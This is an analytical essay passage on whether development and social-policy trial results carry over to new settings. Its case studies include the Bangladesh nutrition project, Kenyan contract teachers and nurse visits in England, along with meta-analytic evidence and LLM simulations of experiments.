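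That forecast could still lead the ministry to the wrong choice. Suppose cash would cut malnutrition by 4 points in any household. Counselling is then better only if mothers control the food in more than 40% of households. The forecaster expects 5 points from counselling and 4 from cash, so it recommends counselling, which achieves only 2.5. A survey of 400 randomly chosen households would have put the share at about 25%, give or take 4 points, and the effect of counselling at between about 2.1 and 2.9 points. With that survey, even a weak forecaster could have correctly recommended cash.

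### When the formula is valid

For the formula to be valid, once an analyst knows a household's group (*z*) and whether it had the programme, knowing its country must not help predict its outcome. To predict only the programme's effect, it is enough that each group gains the same amount in both countries. Group membership must also be fixed before the programme starts. If the ministry grouped children by how much they ate after the counselling, the programme would move children between groups, and the formula would give the wrong answer.

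Having the right kind of *z* matters more than having a lot of data. Pearl and Bareinboim consider applying the results of a Los Angeles trial to New York, where the population is older. Adjusting for age may be right. But suppose nobody recorded age, so the analyst adjusts for language skill, which varies with age but does not influence the outcome. Whether this helps or harms depends on why language skill differs between the cities.

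The same thing could happen to the ministry if the trial recorded whether mothers can read but not who controls the food. Suppose half the mothers in the study could read. Of those, 95% controlled the food, against 65% of the rest, so the trial finds effects of 9.5 and 6.5 points in the two groups. In the target setting only 20% of mothers can read. The formula gives

0.20 × 9.5 + 0.80 × 6.5 = 7.1 points

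Mothers may control the food in 80% of households, as in the trial, and fewer of them may be able to read only because schools opened later. In that case, the true effect is 8 points, and the analyst should not have adjusted the trial's result. But if mothers control the food in only 25% of households, the true effect is 2.5 points. The analyst's data are consistent with both possibilities. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result carries over is a causal question, which no one can answer from statistics alone.

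They acknowledge that their method assumes the analyst already knows, at least roughly, which causal mechanisms differ between the two populations. In their view, researchers prefer to list "threats" to a result because that looks prudent, and seldom state the assumptions that would justify using it because that invites criticism. Deaton and Cartwright reply that although a randomized trial can estimate an effect without a correct account of the causes, researchers must start from one to apply the estimate elsewhere. Both sides seem to be right, since the formula identifies which facts about the target the ministry needs but does not supply them.

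Reweighting cannot show what would happen under conditions the study never included. If health workers visited every household in the study setting each week, the trial contains no unvisited households for an analyst to give more weight to. Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), in *From More to Better*, make the same point about software. A two-week experiment on a coding assistant might cover routine debugging, and users might later adopt it for moving code between systems. More debugging data would not show how well the assistant moves code.

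### The extrapolator's circle

To rely on the foreign trial, the ministry must know that its country is similar enough to the study setting, but it apparently cannot know this without already knowing the effect of counselling in its own country. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. For example, the ministry could check that each step from counselling to taller children also happens in its own country. But once it had confirmed every step, it would already know that counselling works there and would not need the trial.

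Steel's solution is to compare only some steps of the causal process. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, explains the main example, aflatoxins, which are poisons from mould on food. They cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and it would be unethical to feed them to people in a trial. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but that correlation didn't establish the cause. So researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxified it very effectively, while rats and humans didn't. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without tracing the whole process in a living person.

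Steel calls the method comparative process tracing. The researcher compares the two settings where they are most likely to differ, preferably at a late step that any effect has to pass through. If that step looks the same in both, earlier differences probably don't matter.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, doubts that this will help with most policies. Researchers had human data on aflatoxins because people had already eaten them, but a ministry considering a new programme has no such data. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one country because people hung them over their beds. In some places people have used the nets for fishing instead. A second country that has never had nets will have no data on how many people would hang them over their beds, or on how much the nets would protect those who did. Its ministry could get those figures only by handing out nets,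 which is the policy it is trying to decide on.

Researchers can partly remedy this by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking people what they would do with a free net. Khosrowi thinks economists should take this kind of qualitative evidence more seriously, but admits that people overestimate their diligence and may give whatever answer they think will get them a net.

The circle also affects some facts more than others. The ministry can find out from a survey that mothers control the food in 25% of households without already knowing the effect of counselling. The circle arises with the 10 points and the 0, which the ministry has taken from abroad. Khosrowi gives an example of how such figures can change. Extra lessons may make ordinary schooling more effective in one place, because pupils review what they learned in class, and less effective in another, because classmates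 stigmatise the pupils who need them. An analyst who assumed the lessons had the same effect in both places, and adjusted for the difference in how many pupils take them, would make the prediction worse.

### General mechanisms and local facts

The best-known response to this problem from people who run trials comes from the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research network that promotes randomized trials of anti-poverty programmes. *The Generalizability Puzzle*, by two of its researchers, Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster, argues that human behaviour generalises better than particular programmes do. In their hypothetical example, a health agency wants doctors to promote flu vaccination and is thinking of telling them how their patients' vaccination rates compare with those of other doctors' patients. There may be few or no trials of that exact idea, but the agency can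 use the many studies of how people react to learning what their peers do.

The method is to take a general mechanism from the trials and check locally whether its conditions hold. According to Community Jameel's *The generalisability puzzle*, the president of Rwanda asked J-PAL in 2013 for results from across Africa that could guide policy. One candidate was a trial in western Kenya, which Bates (2018) describes in a lecture, *The Generalizability Puzzle*. Staff visited 71 schools chosen at random from 328, showed pupils a ten-minute video, gave them local HIV rates by age and sex, and led a discussion of sex between girls and older men. Childbearing with older men fell by more than 60%.

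The general mechanism is that people avoid a risk once they learn how large it is. For it to work in Rwanda, older men there must be more likely to have HIV than boys of the girls' own age, and the girls must underestimate the difference. Researchers can settle the first point with health statistics and the second with a short questionnaire, without repeating the Kenyan trial. If Rwandan girls already overestimated the risk, accurate figures might reassure them and do harm.

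This is close to what Cartwright asks for. She criticises the US Department of Education for telling schools to look for two or more successful trials, including some in settings like their own, without explaining what makes settings alike. J-PAL's teachers agree with her on this. Their course slides, *The Generalizability Puzzle* (2019), list four "misguided questions", including "What counts as a 'similar enough' new setting?" and how many times an identical programme must succeed before a government expands it. *Working around the Generalizability Puzzle* (Marwah, 2024) quotes Duflo, whom Cartwright criticised, describing the approach similarly: researchers learn something general, and policymakers then tailor the lesson to each context.

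The remaining disagreement is about what to assume when the evidence is thin. Bates and Glennerster expect people to behave in broadly similar ways, whereas Cartwright is "inclined to suspect that everything is different". Researchers can measure how much effects vary between places, so neither assumption has to be based on temperament.

One of Deaton and Cartwright's examples shows why they dislike the term "external validity". A programme gave very poor families livestock or another productive asset, along with training and support. It had lasting benefits in five of the six countries that tried it, but not in Honduras, where the chickens died. Another trial, in South India, failed to reproduce the result, and a yes-or-no test would count that as a failure of external validity. But families in the control group there had access to much the same benefits from other sources. The Indian result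 is therefore weak evidence against the idea that such help can lift people out of poverty. It is a reason for a government to find out what poor families would receive anyway before paying for the programme.

### What a well-read system could check

An AI system that had read everything would be better placed than most advisers to apply these methods, because it could draw on the trials, the theories about why the programmes worked, and the relevant descriptions of family life.

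| Requirement | What a system could learn by reading | What might need new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared causal law | Whether a mechanism has held in many places | Whether local institutions or customs block it |
| Support factors | Official figures on clinics, schools and prices | Conditions that everyone took for granted |
| Same role in both places | Household surveys and anthropologists' accounts | Who makes the decisions in these households today |
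| Unbroken causal chain | Links that other programmes have tested | How people react to something they have never met |

The middle column is important. Cartwright notes that the researcher Howard White identified one of the main obstacles in Bangladesh by reading anthropology. The officials who designed the project apparently missed it, but a system that had read the same books might have noticed it. Even without a survey on who controls food in the ministry's country, a system could estimate the share from studies of marriage, shopping and inheritance there. How much that narrowed the range of 0 to 10 points would depend on how good those studies were.

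*Building an Atlas of Social Experiments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts the effect in one experiment by taking a weighted average of the effects in similar experiments. It makes no prediction if nothing in its archive is close enough. When it did make a prediction, it got the direction of the effect right in 98% of cases, averaged over two collections. But it made predictions for only 59 of 288 experiments in management and psychology, and for 531 of 1,580 findings in education. The education result is also less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5.4 got 91% of the directions right from the descriptions alone.

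Zhang and colleagues also derive a three-part limit on the system's error. The first part depends on how far the new experiment is from the old ones, and the second on how unevenly effects change between them. Adding experiments to the archive can reduce both. The third comes from factors that the descriptions leave out, and a larger archive with the same omissions doesn't remove it.

Such omissions are common even in organisations that constantly run experiments. Chou and colleagues, who include researchers at Netflix, Spotify and Microsoft, report that knowledge about past experiments is often scattered across documents or was never written down. They see extracting what the documents contain as a promising use for AI. However, AI can't extract details that nobody recorded, such as the weekly visits by health workers.

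A good system might still help the ministry by working out which missing facts matter. In the example above, it could calculate that the choice between counselling and cash depends on whether mothers control the food in more than 40% of households, which the ministry could then ask about in a survey. Other facts can't be collected by survey yet. For example, fathers may not know how they would react to a compulsory parenting class until they have to attend one.

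## Programmes that worked in one place and failed in another

Researchers have sometimes measured a programme's effects both in its original setting and in a later one. Nutrition counselling did little in Bangladesh after apparent success in southern India. Contract teachers raised test scores in Kenya when a charity managed them, but apparently not when the government did. Nurse visits to young mothers worked in the United States but had no effect on the main outcomes in an English trial. A package of help for very poor families transferred much better.

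### Tamil Nadu's nutrition project and its copy

The Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project began in 1980 with World Bank money. At each of about 9,000 village centres, a local woman weighed young children every month. If a child's growth faltered, she fed the child at the centre every day for at least three months and advised the mother on feeding. The designers thought that poor childcare practices caused most malnutrition, so they expected the lasting benefit to come from the advice.

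The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation Report, India, Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project* (1994) reported that the share of participating children who were malnourished fell by 2.1 to 3.0 percentage points a year, compared with 0.3 to 1.1 points in three districts without the project. After making several such comparisons, the evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the improvement to the project and other nutrition programmes in the same areas. The project had not been randomly assigned, and the evaluators had no pure control areas.

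That comparison overstates the project's success, because the figures for participants come from the project's own records and the others come from a separate survey. The survey also covered five project districts, where the yearly fall averaged 1.4 points, compared with 0.7 in the three districts without the project. This second comparison may understate the project's effect, since the survey included children who never took part. The evidence still favoured the project, but less strongly than its worldwide reputation suggested.

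Bangladesh seemed an obvious place to try next. Two-thirds of its children under five were stunted in the early 1980s. World Bank staff argued that how families fed young children mattered at least as much as poverty, although the Bank's 1985 study had blamed malnutrition there mainly on poverty and a lack of rural jobs.

Howard White and colleagues in the World Bank's evaluation department later reviewed the files for the Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report, Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005). Before the project was approved, British aid officials had questioned whether the approach was right and wanted to understand malnutrition in Bangladesh better first. The Bangladeshi government had suggested a smaller pilot. The Bank commissioned a video to make its case and sent officials to see the projects in Tamil Nadu and Indonesia. It also cut the plan from 70 subdistricts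 to 40 and agreed to phase the project in, then approved the credit in May 1995.

The project aimed to reduce severe malnutrition among under-twos by 40% and moderate malnutrition by 25%. Severe malnutrition fell by 61% between 1996 and 2003, while moderate malnutrition rose. But by the end, the project areas were no longer doing significantly better than comparison areas. Save the Children's *Thin on the Ground* found that in 2002 severe malnutrition affected 11% of children in project areas and 12% elsewhere, and moderate malnutrition affected 35% and 36%. White's team used better-matched comparison areas and found differences in the project's favour of 0.2 percentage points for severe malnutrition and 1.2 for moderate.

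A forecaster asked in 1995 whether severe malnutrition in the project areas would fall by at least 40% would have been right to say yes. Rice harvests grew quickly in the late 1990s, rice became cheaper, and children's nutrition improved generally. A forecaster who foresaw this would have earned an excellent score on that question. The Bank could easily have taken the forecast as a reason to go ahead with the project, even though its treatment effect was close to zero.

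### Why the copy failed

Cartwright draws on White's work to explain the failure. In Tamil Nadu, the project's food added to what children ate. In Bangladesh, many families fed it to a child in place of the usual meals and gave those meals to someone else. The advice also reached the wrong people, because in rural Bangladesh men do the shopping, and in households that include a mother-in-law, she is in charge of the women's side of the home. The Bank's appraisal of the project referred to mothers 35 times, and to husbands and mothers-in-law once each.

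Some evidence supports both parts of this explanation. White's team reports that 32% of women who received food during pregnancy had shared it, and that many of the others ate no more than usual. At least half the women and a quarter of the children ate the food at home, although the project required them to eat it at the centre. In *The impact of food supplementation on infant weight gain in rural Bangladesh*, Begum, Mascie-Taylor and Nahar cite project research in which 28% of children replaced at least part of their home food with the project's food.

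But the project also failed to deliver much of the food. Begum and her co-authors followed 526 infants in one rural area. By the project's own criteria, 368 should have received food, but workers gave it to only 111 of them (30%). They also gave it to 21 infants who didn't qualify. Only 27% of the infants they fed got food on all 90 days. When White's team showed ten workers four sample growth charts, none of the ten recognised the chart of a healthy child. In Tamil Nadu, workers had 60 days of training before they started.

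A rough calculation suggests that missed deliveries mattered more than substitution. Of every 100 eligible children, workers fed about 30. If the supplement replaced some home food for 28% of those, about 22 children got the full supplement. Without substitution, all 30 would have got it. If workers had reached all 100 and the substitution rate had stayed the same, 72 would have got it.

However, missed deliveries can't explain everything, because Begum and colleagues found that eligible infants who received food gained no more weight than eligible infants who didn't. This is weak evidence that the food was useless, because the infants weren't randomly assigned to receive food and most of those who received it missed some of it.

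### Where Save the Children and the World Bank disagree

Save the Children said it could find no evidence that the World Bank's nutrition projects were improving children's nutrition. Anna Taylor, who wrote its report, complained in VOA's *Save The Children Critical Of World Bank Programs* (2003) that the projects began with very little analysis of what caused malnutrition. According to the Mail & Guardian, the charity found that only 20% of eligible children were getting the extra food and that many mothers were too poor to act on what they had learned.

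White's team accepted much of this. It agreed that the Bank had copied a blueprint with little effort to adapt it, and it lowered the project's official rating from satisfactory to moderately unsatisfactory. It found that mothers in project areas knew more about nutrition but often couldn't use the knowledge. 94% said that pregnant women should avoid hard work, but only 53% avoided it. The main reason was lack of money and time, and mothers-in-law were a lesser one.

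Save the Children concluded that the programme had no effect, while the Bank's evaluators found very little. The evaluators also thought that feeding had helped the most malnourished children. The two disagreed more about whether the approach could have worked. The evaluators noted that it had succeeded in Tamil Nadu, so they blamed the failure on poor training and mothers' lack of resources and did not reject weighing and counselling altogether. Save the Children put more weight on poverty, which better training would not have fixed.

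The two agreed that the results didn't justify the Bank's 1998 decision to expand the project nationwide, which it made before anyone had evaluated the project thoroughly. In the World Bank's *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?*, White and colleagues estimated that simply giving families rice would have saved lives at about half the cost.

### Contract teachers in Kenya

One programme both worked and failed within Kenya. In *School Governance, Teacher Incentives, and Pupil-Teacher Ratios*, Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2015) studied a scheme in western Kenya in which parent-teacher associations hired new teachers on short-term contracts, on the theory that people work harder when they can lose their jobs. Duflo and colleagues report that these teachers earned about a quarter as much as civil servants but were absent one day a week less, and that test scores in their classes were about 0.3 SD higher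 after 19 months.

A charity had run that scheme, but in 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would pay for contract teachers itself. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) tested whether the government's version would work as well. They randomly assigned 192 state primary schools, most with large classes, to three groups of 64. Schools in one group got a contract teacher managed by the government, schools in another got one managed by the charity World Vision, and the rest got none. The contract terms were the same in both cases. The programme ran for 17 months, and the researchers tested pupils in English and maths.

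The effects below are in SD units, relative to the schools without a contract teacher.

| Method | Charity | Government | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Adjusted for schools' earlier scores | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Each school compared with its own past | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.20 |

The famous result, in which the charity succeeded and the government failed, appears in the last two rows but not in the first. By chance, pupils in the government's schools were already about 0.14 SD ahead of pupils in the comparison schools before any teacher arrived. They finished 0.12 SD ahead, so they had gained nothing relative to the comparison pupils.

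The adjustment is reasonable, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had tampered with the lottery. But the gap of 0.16 is significant only at the 10% level, so it is less certain than most summaries suggest. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, for example, reports the zero for the government's schools without mentioning the adjustment. A forecaster that learned about the trial from summaries would be overconfident about the gap.

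The trouble in the government's schools started in October 2010, four months into the trial, when the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them, sued, and eventually called a national strike. In September 2011 the government gave in and made the 18,000 permanent.

The teachers in the trial were not part of the deal, but those who worked for the government may have expected to benefit from it. About 38% of them said the union represented their interests, compared with 15% of the charity's teachers. A teacher who expects a permanent job has less reason to fear the end of a contract. Where the government's teachers had no contact with the union or the 18,000 new hires, the gap between government and charity was about half as large.

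The government also managed the programme less well, paying its teachers three months late on average, while the charity paid two months late. Bold and colleagues calculate that one extra month of delay could account for a third of the gap. Both this and the union explanation rest on correlations within a small trial, so the fractions are only suggestive.

The Kenyan government may still be able to run such a scheme. Scores rose by 0.53 SD where it offered higher pay, hired centrally and trained school committees to supervise the teacher, though only four schools had that combination, so the figure is very uncertain. The national programme left out the committee training, which seems to have been one of the more useful parts.

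### Nurse visits in England

In the Nurse-Family Partnership, a trained nurse regularly visits a first-time mother at home from early pregnancy until the child is two. David Olds and colleagues tested it in three American cities, starting in Elmira, New York, in the late 1970s. In Memphis, 36% of visited mothers became pregnant again within two years, compared with 47% of the others, and the visited mothers' children had fewer injuries. In Elmira, visited mothers had fewer verified reports of child abuse or neglect over the next 15 years. These were randomized trials with different kinds of families, so England had much better evidence than Bangladesh did.

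Michael Robling and colleagues published the results of the English trial in 2016. They recruited 1,645 first-time mothers aged 19 or under at 18 sites. All the mothers could use the normal health and social services, and half, chosen at random, also had a nurse. The researchers measured four main outcomes.

| Outcome | With a nurse | Usual care only |
|---|---|---|
| Mother smoked late in pregnancy | 56% | 56% |
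| Average birthweight | 3,217 g | 3,198 g |
| Mother pregnant again within two years | 66% | 66% |
| Child attended A&E or entered hospital within two years | 81% | 77% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Robling and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not justify continuing the programme.

The usual explanation is that English mothers already had plenty of help. Midwives and family doctors are free, and health visitors (nurses who specialise in young children) see every family with a new baby. Suppose a partnership nurse brings any mother up to 70 points on a test of childcare knowledge. If mothers without such a nurse score 50 in America and 68 in England, the treatment effect is 20 points in America and 2 in England, although the nurses do equally good work.

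This probably explains some of the disappointment, but it doesn't fit the figures for smoking and pregnancy well. Two-thirds of the English mothers who had only usual care were pregnant again within two years, a larger share than in Memphis, so usual care had left plenty of room for improvement. A Dutch trial of the same programme also counts against the explanation. The Netherlands has extensive free care for young children too, yet by the age of three, 11% of visited children had been reported to child protection services, compared with 19% of the others. The Dutch researchers selected women who had several problems besides being young, whereas the English trial accepted teenagers largely because of their age, so perhaps the programme only helps mothers in greater difficulty.

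Robling and colleagues later followed the English children through official records until they were about seven. They found no difference in child protection measures, but the visited children were somewhat more likely to reach a good level of development by the end of their first school year, and to read at the expected standard two years later. Both results were only just significant, and the researchers had looked at many outcomes, so chance could have produced them. If they are real, the 2016 trial measured the wrong things or measured too early, and the programme transferred better than it seemed to.

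### A programme that mostly transferred

The livestock programme that Deaton and Cartwright discuss is called the graduation programme. The Bangladeshi charity BRAC, which also ran part of the nutrition project, developed it in 2002 for families too poor to benefit from small loans. Families receive food or cash and regular visits for about two years, after which they should be able to manage on their own, or "graduate".

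Charities and researchers tested whether this would work elsewhere. In 2015, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported on randomized trials with 10,495 households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. A year after the support ended, families in the programme consumed about 0.12 standard deviations more than comparison families and owned about 0.25 standard deviations more in assets. The researchers estimated that benefits exceeded costs in every country except Honduras, where disease killed many of the chickens. In the other countries, benefits ranged from 1.3 times the cost in Ghana to 4.3 times in India. In the Indian trial, gains in consumption kept growing for seven years and were still there after ten.

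One likely reason for the general success is that local organisations could adapt the programme. They chose animals and goods that people in the area could sall, and set the allowance to suit local conditions. A goat in Ethiopia and a guinea pig in Peru can both give a family an income, which is the kind of match Cartwright requires. The Bangladeshi nutrition project kept the concrete details of the Indian one, but they did not have the same effect in Bangladesh.

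A forecaster who knew about BRAC's success but nothing about the six countries might have given each an 80% chance. The forecaster's Brier score would have been (5 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 6 = 0.14, clearly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But a Honduran official would have learned nothing about the chickens from the forecast.

### What a superhuman forecaster could have known

Some causes of these failures had already been described in print when the decisions were made, others would have required fieldwork to find, and a few did not exist until the policy created them. The table sorts the main causes into these three groups.

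| Cause | When or how a forecaster could have learned of it |
|---|---|
| Bangladeshi mothers often did not control shopping or meals | In print: anthropologists had described it |
| Families may use free food in place of meals | In print: the 1994 report on Tamil Nadu warned of it |
| English mothers already had free, regular care | In print: it was official policy |
| Bangladeshi nutrition workers misread growth charts | Local inquiry: a short test revealed it |
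| The Kenyan government paid contract teachers late | Local inquiry: payroll records would show it |
| Chickens in Honduras were vulnerable to disease | Local inquiry: vets or a small trial flock might have shown it |
| Kenyan contract teachers came to expect permanent jobs | Set off by the policy: the union fought the national hiring |

The best argument for consulting a superhuman forecaster is that some causes of the failure were already in print. They appeared in the anthropology that White read and in a warning about substitution that the Bank's own evaluators wrote five months before the Bank approved the Bangladeshi project. A system that knew of both would at least have had reason to lower its estimate.

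It is much less clear how far the forecaster should have lowered its estimate. In 1995 it would also have read that the Tamil Nadu project was a great success and that rising incomes improve nutrition surprisingly little. Mothers-in-law influence decisions in many Indian households too, so their influence in Bangladesh was only a reason for doubt. The English case is harder still, because a forecaster who knew all about usual care might also have predicted failure in the Netherlands, where the programme seems to have worked.

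Simple local checks could have settled some questions. White's team needed only ten workers and four drawings to discover that the workers couldn't read growth charts, and a supervisor could have done the same in the project's first month. No document contained the answer, but a forecaster could have suggested the test if it had identified training as a possible weak point. It had reason to do so, because in the 1994 report the evaluators credited much of the success in Tamil Nadu to the selection, training and supervision of workers.

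The Kenyan teachers' expectations are different, because no reading or local inquiry in 2009 could have uncovered a settlement that the union won in 2011. A good forecaster could still have anticipated opposition, since teachers' unions in many countries have opposed similar reforms, although Chile's worked with the government on one. The earlier Kenyan trial gave no sign of this because a few contract teachers in one region were no threat to anyone. Expanding a programme can have other effects too. When California cut class sizes across the state, it suddenly needed thousands more teachers.

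Some causes belong in more than one group. For example, the policy also caused the substitution in Bangladesh, because families changed their meals in response to the food the project gave them. The risk had already been published, but its extent became clear only once the food arrived.

This sorting is a judgement made after the fact. It is easy to single out the mother-in-law from the anthropological literature once the project has failed and someone has explained why. A forecaster in 1995 would have found dozens of other possible obstacles in the same literature, most of which turned out not to matter. In a fair test, the forecaster would rank the obstacles before anyone knew the result.

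The people who had doubts at the time deserve some credit. British officials wanted to know more about malnutrition in Bangladesh, and the Bangladeshi government wanted a smaller pilot. A system could have forecast more accurately than the Bank's staff and still given worse advice than the British officials or the Bangladeshi government.

These cases also do not show how often programmes fail to transfer. They are well known because the failures were surprising and researchers documented them unusually well. Someone who picked four successes instead could make transfer look easy. To estimate how common failure is, researchers need to collect results from many programmes regardless of outcome.

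## How much effects vary and how well AI predicts them

The economist Eva Vivalt has made such a collection for programmes in developing countries. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) uses it to measure how well existing evaluations of a programme predict the result of another evaluation of it. The collection covers 20 types of programme, including school meals, deworming and conditional cash transfers. According to Collins's *Generalisability*, it holds 15,024 estimates from 635 papers.

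Vivalt compared only studies of the same type of programme and the same outcome, such as the effect of deworming on children's weight. For the typical combination of programme and outcome, someone using the existing evidence to guess whether another study would find a positive or a negative effect would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Vivalt also predicted each study's effect from the average effect for its combination. The root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) was typically 2.49 times that average. For a programme that raises test scores by 0.10 SD on average, the error would be about 0.25 SD. If the results followed a bell curve, about a third of studies would find that the programme lowered scores.

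Many programmes have effects close to zero, and chance alone can then make an estimate negative, so a wrong sign often means only that the programme did very little. Hear This Idea's *Eva Vivalt on Evidence-Based Policy and Forecasting Social Science* (2021), which quotes both figures, therefore goes too far in concluding that a programme with good evidence behind it ends up hurting people in almost 40% of cases. Squaring the errors also gives a lot of weight to a few large misses. The median gap between one study's result and the average was slightly under half of the average in an early draft of the study, which Vivalt describes in *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*.

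Some programmes are much more predictable than others. Bed nets reliably reduce malaria, and conditional cash transfers reliably raise school enrolment. But for most outcomes of microfinance (small loans to poor people), existing studies predicted the sign of another study's effect only slightly better than chance, according to slides Vivalt (2019) presented on a later draft. A net stops mosquitoes in much the same way everywhere, while the value of a loan depends on the borrower's business opportunities.

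### How much of the variation is real

Two trials in identical villages would still give different results by chance, so some of the spread between studies is noise. VoxDev's *Understanding the average effect of microcredit* describes a reanalysis of microcredit trials which found that noise made up about 60% of the observed variation. If that is a share of the variance, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.10, then the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.06 (0.10 × √0.4). The article concludes that each trial's results are a reasonably good guide to the others', and that effects vary less than Vivalt and others suggested.

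Vivalt's 2019 slides give the share of noise as only 9% across all the programmes. Microcredit could be unusual, or the two methods could measure different things. The J-PAL approach draws on work by Glennerster and Bates. Glennerster also thinks generalising is much less of a problem than Vivalt does and isn't convinced by how Vivalt measured it, according to the forum post *Do Prof Eva Vivalt’s results show ‘evidence-based’ development isn’t all it’s cut out to be?*

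Vivalt's 61% describes a very simple forecaster, one that knows only the earlier results. Vivalt found that accounting for the studies' characteristics appreciably reduces the unexplained variation. One characteristic that matters a lot to the ministry is who ran the programme. Government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even among studies of similar size.

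### Biased evidence from the right place

If a programme already exists in a country, its government can compare the people who take part with the people who don't. This comparison uses local data, but it is biased by who chooses to take part, as in the tutoring example, where rich districts chose the scheme. *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2015) tested such comparisons against trials from elsewhere for several policies, including microcredit, migration and education programmes. The biased local estimates predicted the true local effect with a lower mean squared error than trials from another setting did. More trials from elsewhere reduced this advantage but did not necessarily reverse it.

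A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that a programme's true effect varies between countries with a standard deviation of 0.20, and that every trial is large enough for chance to be negligible. A trial in one foreign country then misses the local effect by a root-mean-square error of √2 × 0.20 = 0.28, because both countries differ from the average. The average of ten foreign trials misses by 0.21, and adding more trials cannot bring the error below 0.20. If the bias in local estimates is typically 0.25, the local estimate is more accurate than one foreign trial but less accurate than the average of ten. If the bias is typically 0.15, the local estimate is more accurate than the average of any number of foreign trials.

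Pritchett and Sandefur (2013) argue in *Context Matters for Size* that anyone who applies one trial's result to every country must assume that the bias in simple comparisons varies between countries while the effect doesn't. Suppose private-school pupils outscore state-school pupils by 0.1 SD in one country and 0.5 SD in another, and a trial in a third country finds that private schooling raises scores by 0.3 SD. Applying the 0.3 everywhere means believing that the simple comparison is 0.2 SD too low in the first country and 0.2 SD too high in the second. They complain that reviews of evidence rarely state this assumption, let alone defend it. Using data on private schooling, Pritchett (2021) calculates that, under plausible assumptions, relying only on the rigorous evidence would make the prediction error three times as large as using each country's own biased figures.

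A good forecaster could combine both kinds of evidence. In the calculation above, one foreign trial has an error of 0.28 and a local estimate has an error of 0.25. If these errors are unrelated and neither estimate is too high or too low on average, the best weighted average of the two has an error of about 0.19. But local estimates exist only for programmes that a country already has, and the ministry's programme would be new.

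### Nudges in journals and in government

Published trials can also mislead because journals prefer striking results. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) studied nudges, small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reworded letter. It compared trials in academic journals with 126 trials covering 23 million people, which included every trial by two of the largest "nudge units" that work with governments in the United States. Nudges in the journal trials raised the share of people who did what the organisation wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

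DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of this gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, rather than to a failure to transfer. Suppose a nudge adds 1.4 points and a small trial measures its effect with a standard error of 3 points. The result is statistically significant only if the estimate is at least 5.9 points. If journals publish only significant successes, every published estimate will be at least four times the true effect, even for the people in the trial. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges themselves.

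A forecaster that took published results at face value would therefore overestimate the effects of nudges everywhere. Unlike a missing fact about one country, this error shows up quickly once someone scores the forecasts against trials that researchers report regardless of the result.

### Simulating the people in an experiment

Researchers can use a language model to forecast a treatment effect by having it answer as the participants might, with and without the intervention, and comparing the answers. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, using 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, predicted the effects about as accurately as pooled human forecasts did. It also did well on studies that were still unpublished when its training data ended,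 so it wasn't just recalling results from that data.

The researchers also tested the predictions on 15 megastudies, large studies that each test many interventions at once. The predictions correlated less well with the 606 effects in these studies, but about as well as experts' pooled predictions did.

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, which a correlation doesn't show. If three programmes have effects of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 SD and a forecaster predicts 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, the correlation is perfect. But a government that needs at least 0.15 SD to justify the cost would fund two programmes when only one is worthwhile.

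Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, show how much the exaggeration mattered for the 156 effects about which the original researchers had stated hypotheses. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured effects, but their squared error was only 10% lower than that of predicting zero every time. When each prediction was shrunk by a factor learned from the other studies, the reduction rose to 66%. GPT-4's predictions were useful for judging which interventions would work better, but their sizes needed correcting before anyone could use them in a budget.

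Shao and colleagues counted a simulation as matching a human result when the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two effects lay within 0.20 SD of zero. If the human effect is 0.05 SD with a standard error of 0.04, the interval around it runs from about −0.02 to 0.12, so a prediction of zero counts as a match. GPT-4 matched 58 of the 156 effects, but predicting zero would have matched 72, including 42 of GPT-4's 58. The other 16 are better evidence of skill, because a simulation in which the interventions had no effect and results varied only by chance would have been expected to get fewer than two such matches.

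Shao and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to simulate two experiments in which researchers told people how many of their compatriots cared about climate change. It had the same problem, matching three of four effects on people's intentions when a prediction of zero would have matched all four. The model also underestimated how much people changed their beliefs about what others thought, predicting a change of 0.065 SD when the actual change was 0.351 SD. It did predict larger changes among people who had most underestimated others' concern, which a prediction of zero could not do.

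### Realistic answers and accurate effects

A simulation can also closely match people's answers and still get the effect wrong. Suppose average support for a climate policy is 60 out of 100 without a message and 63 with it. A simulation that gives 58 and 68 is close to both averages, but the effect it implies is 10 points, while the true effect is 3.

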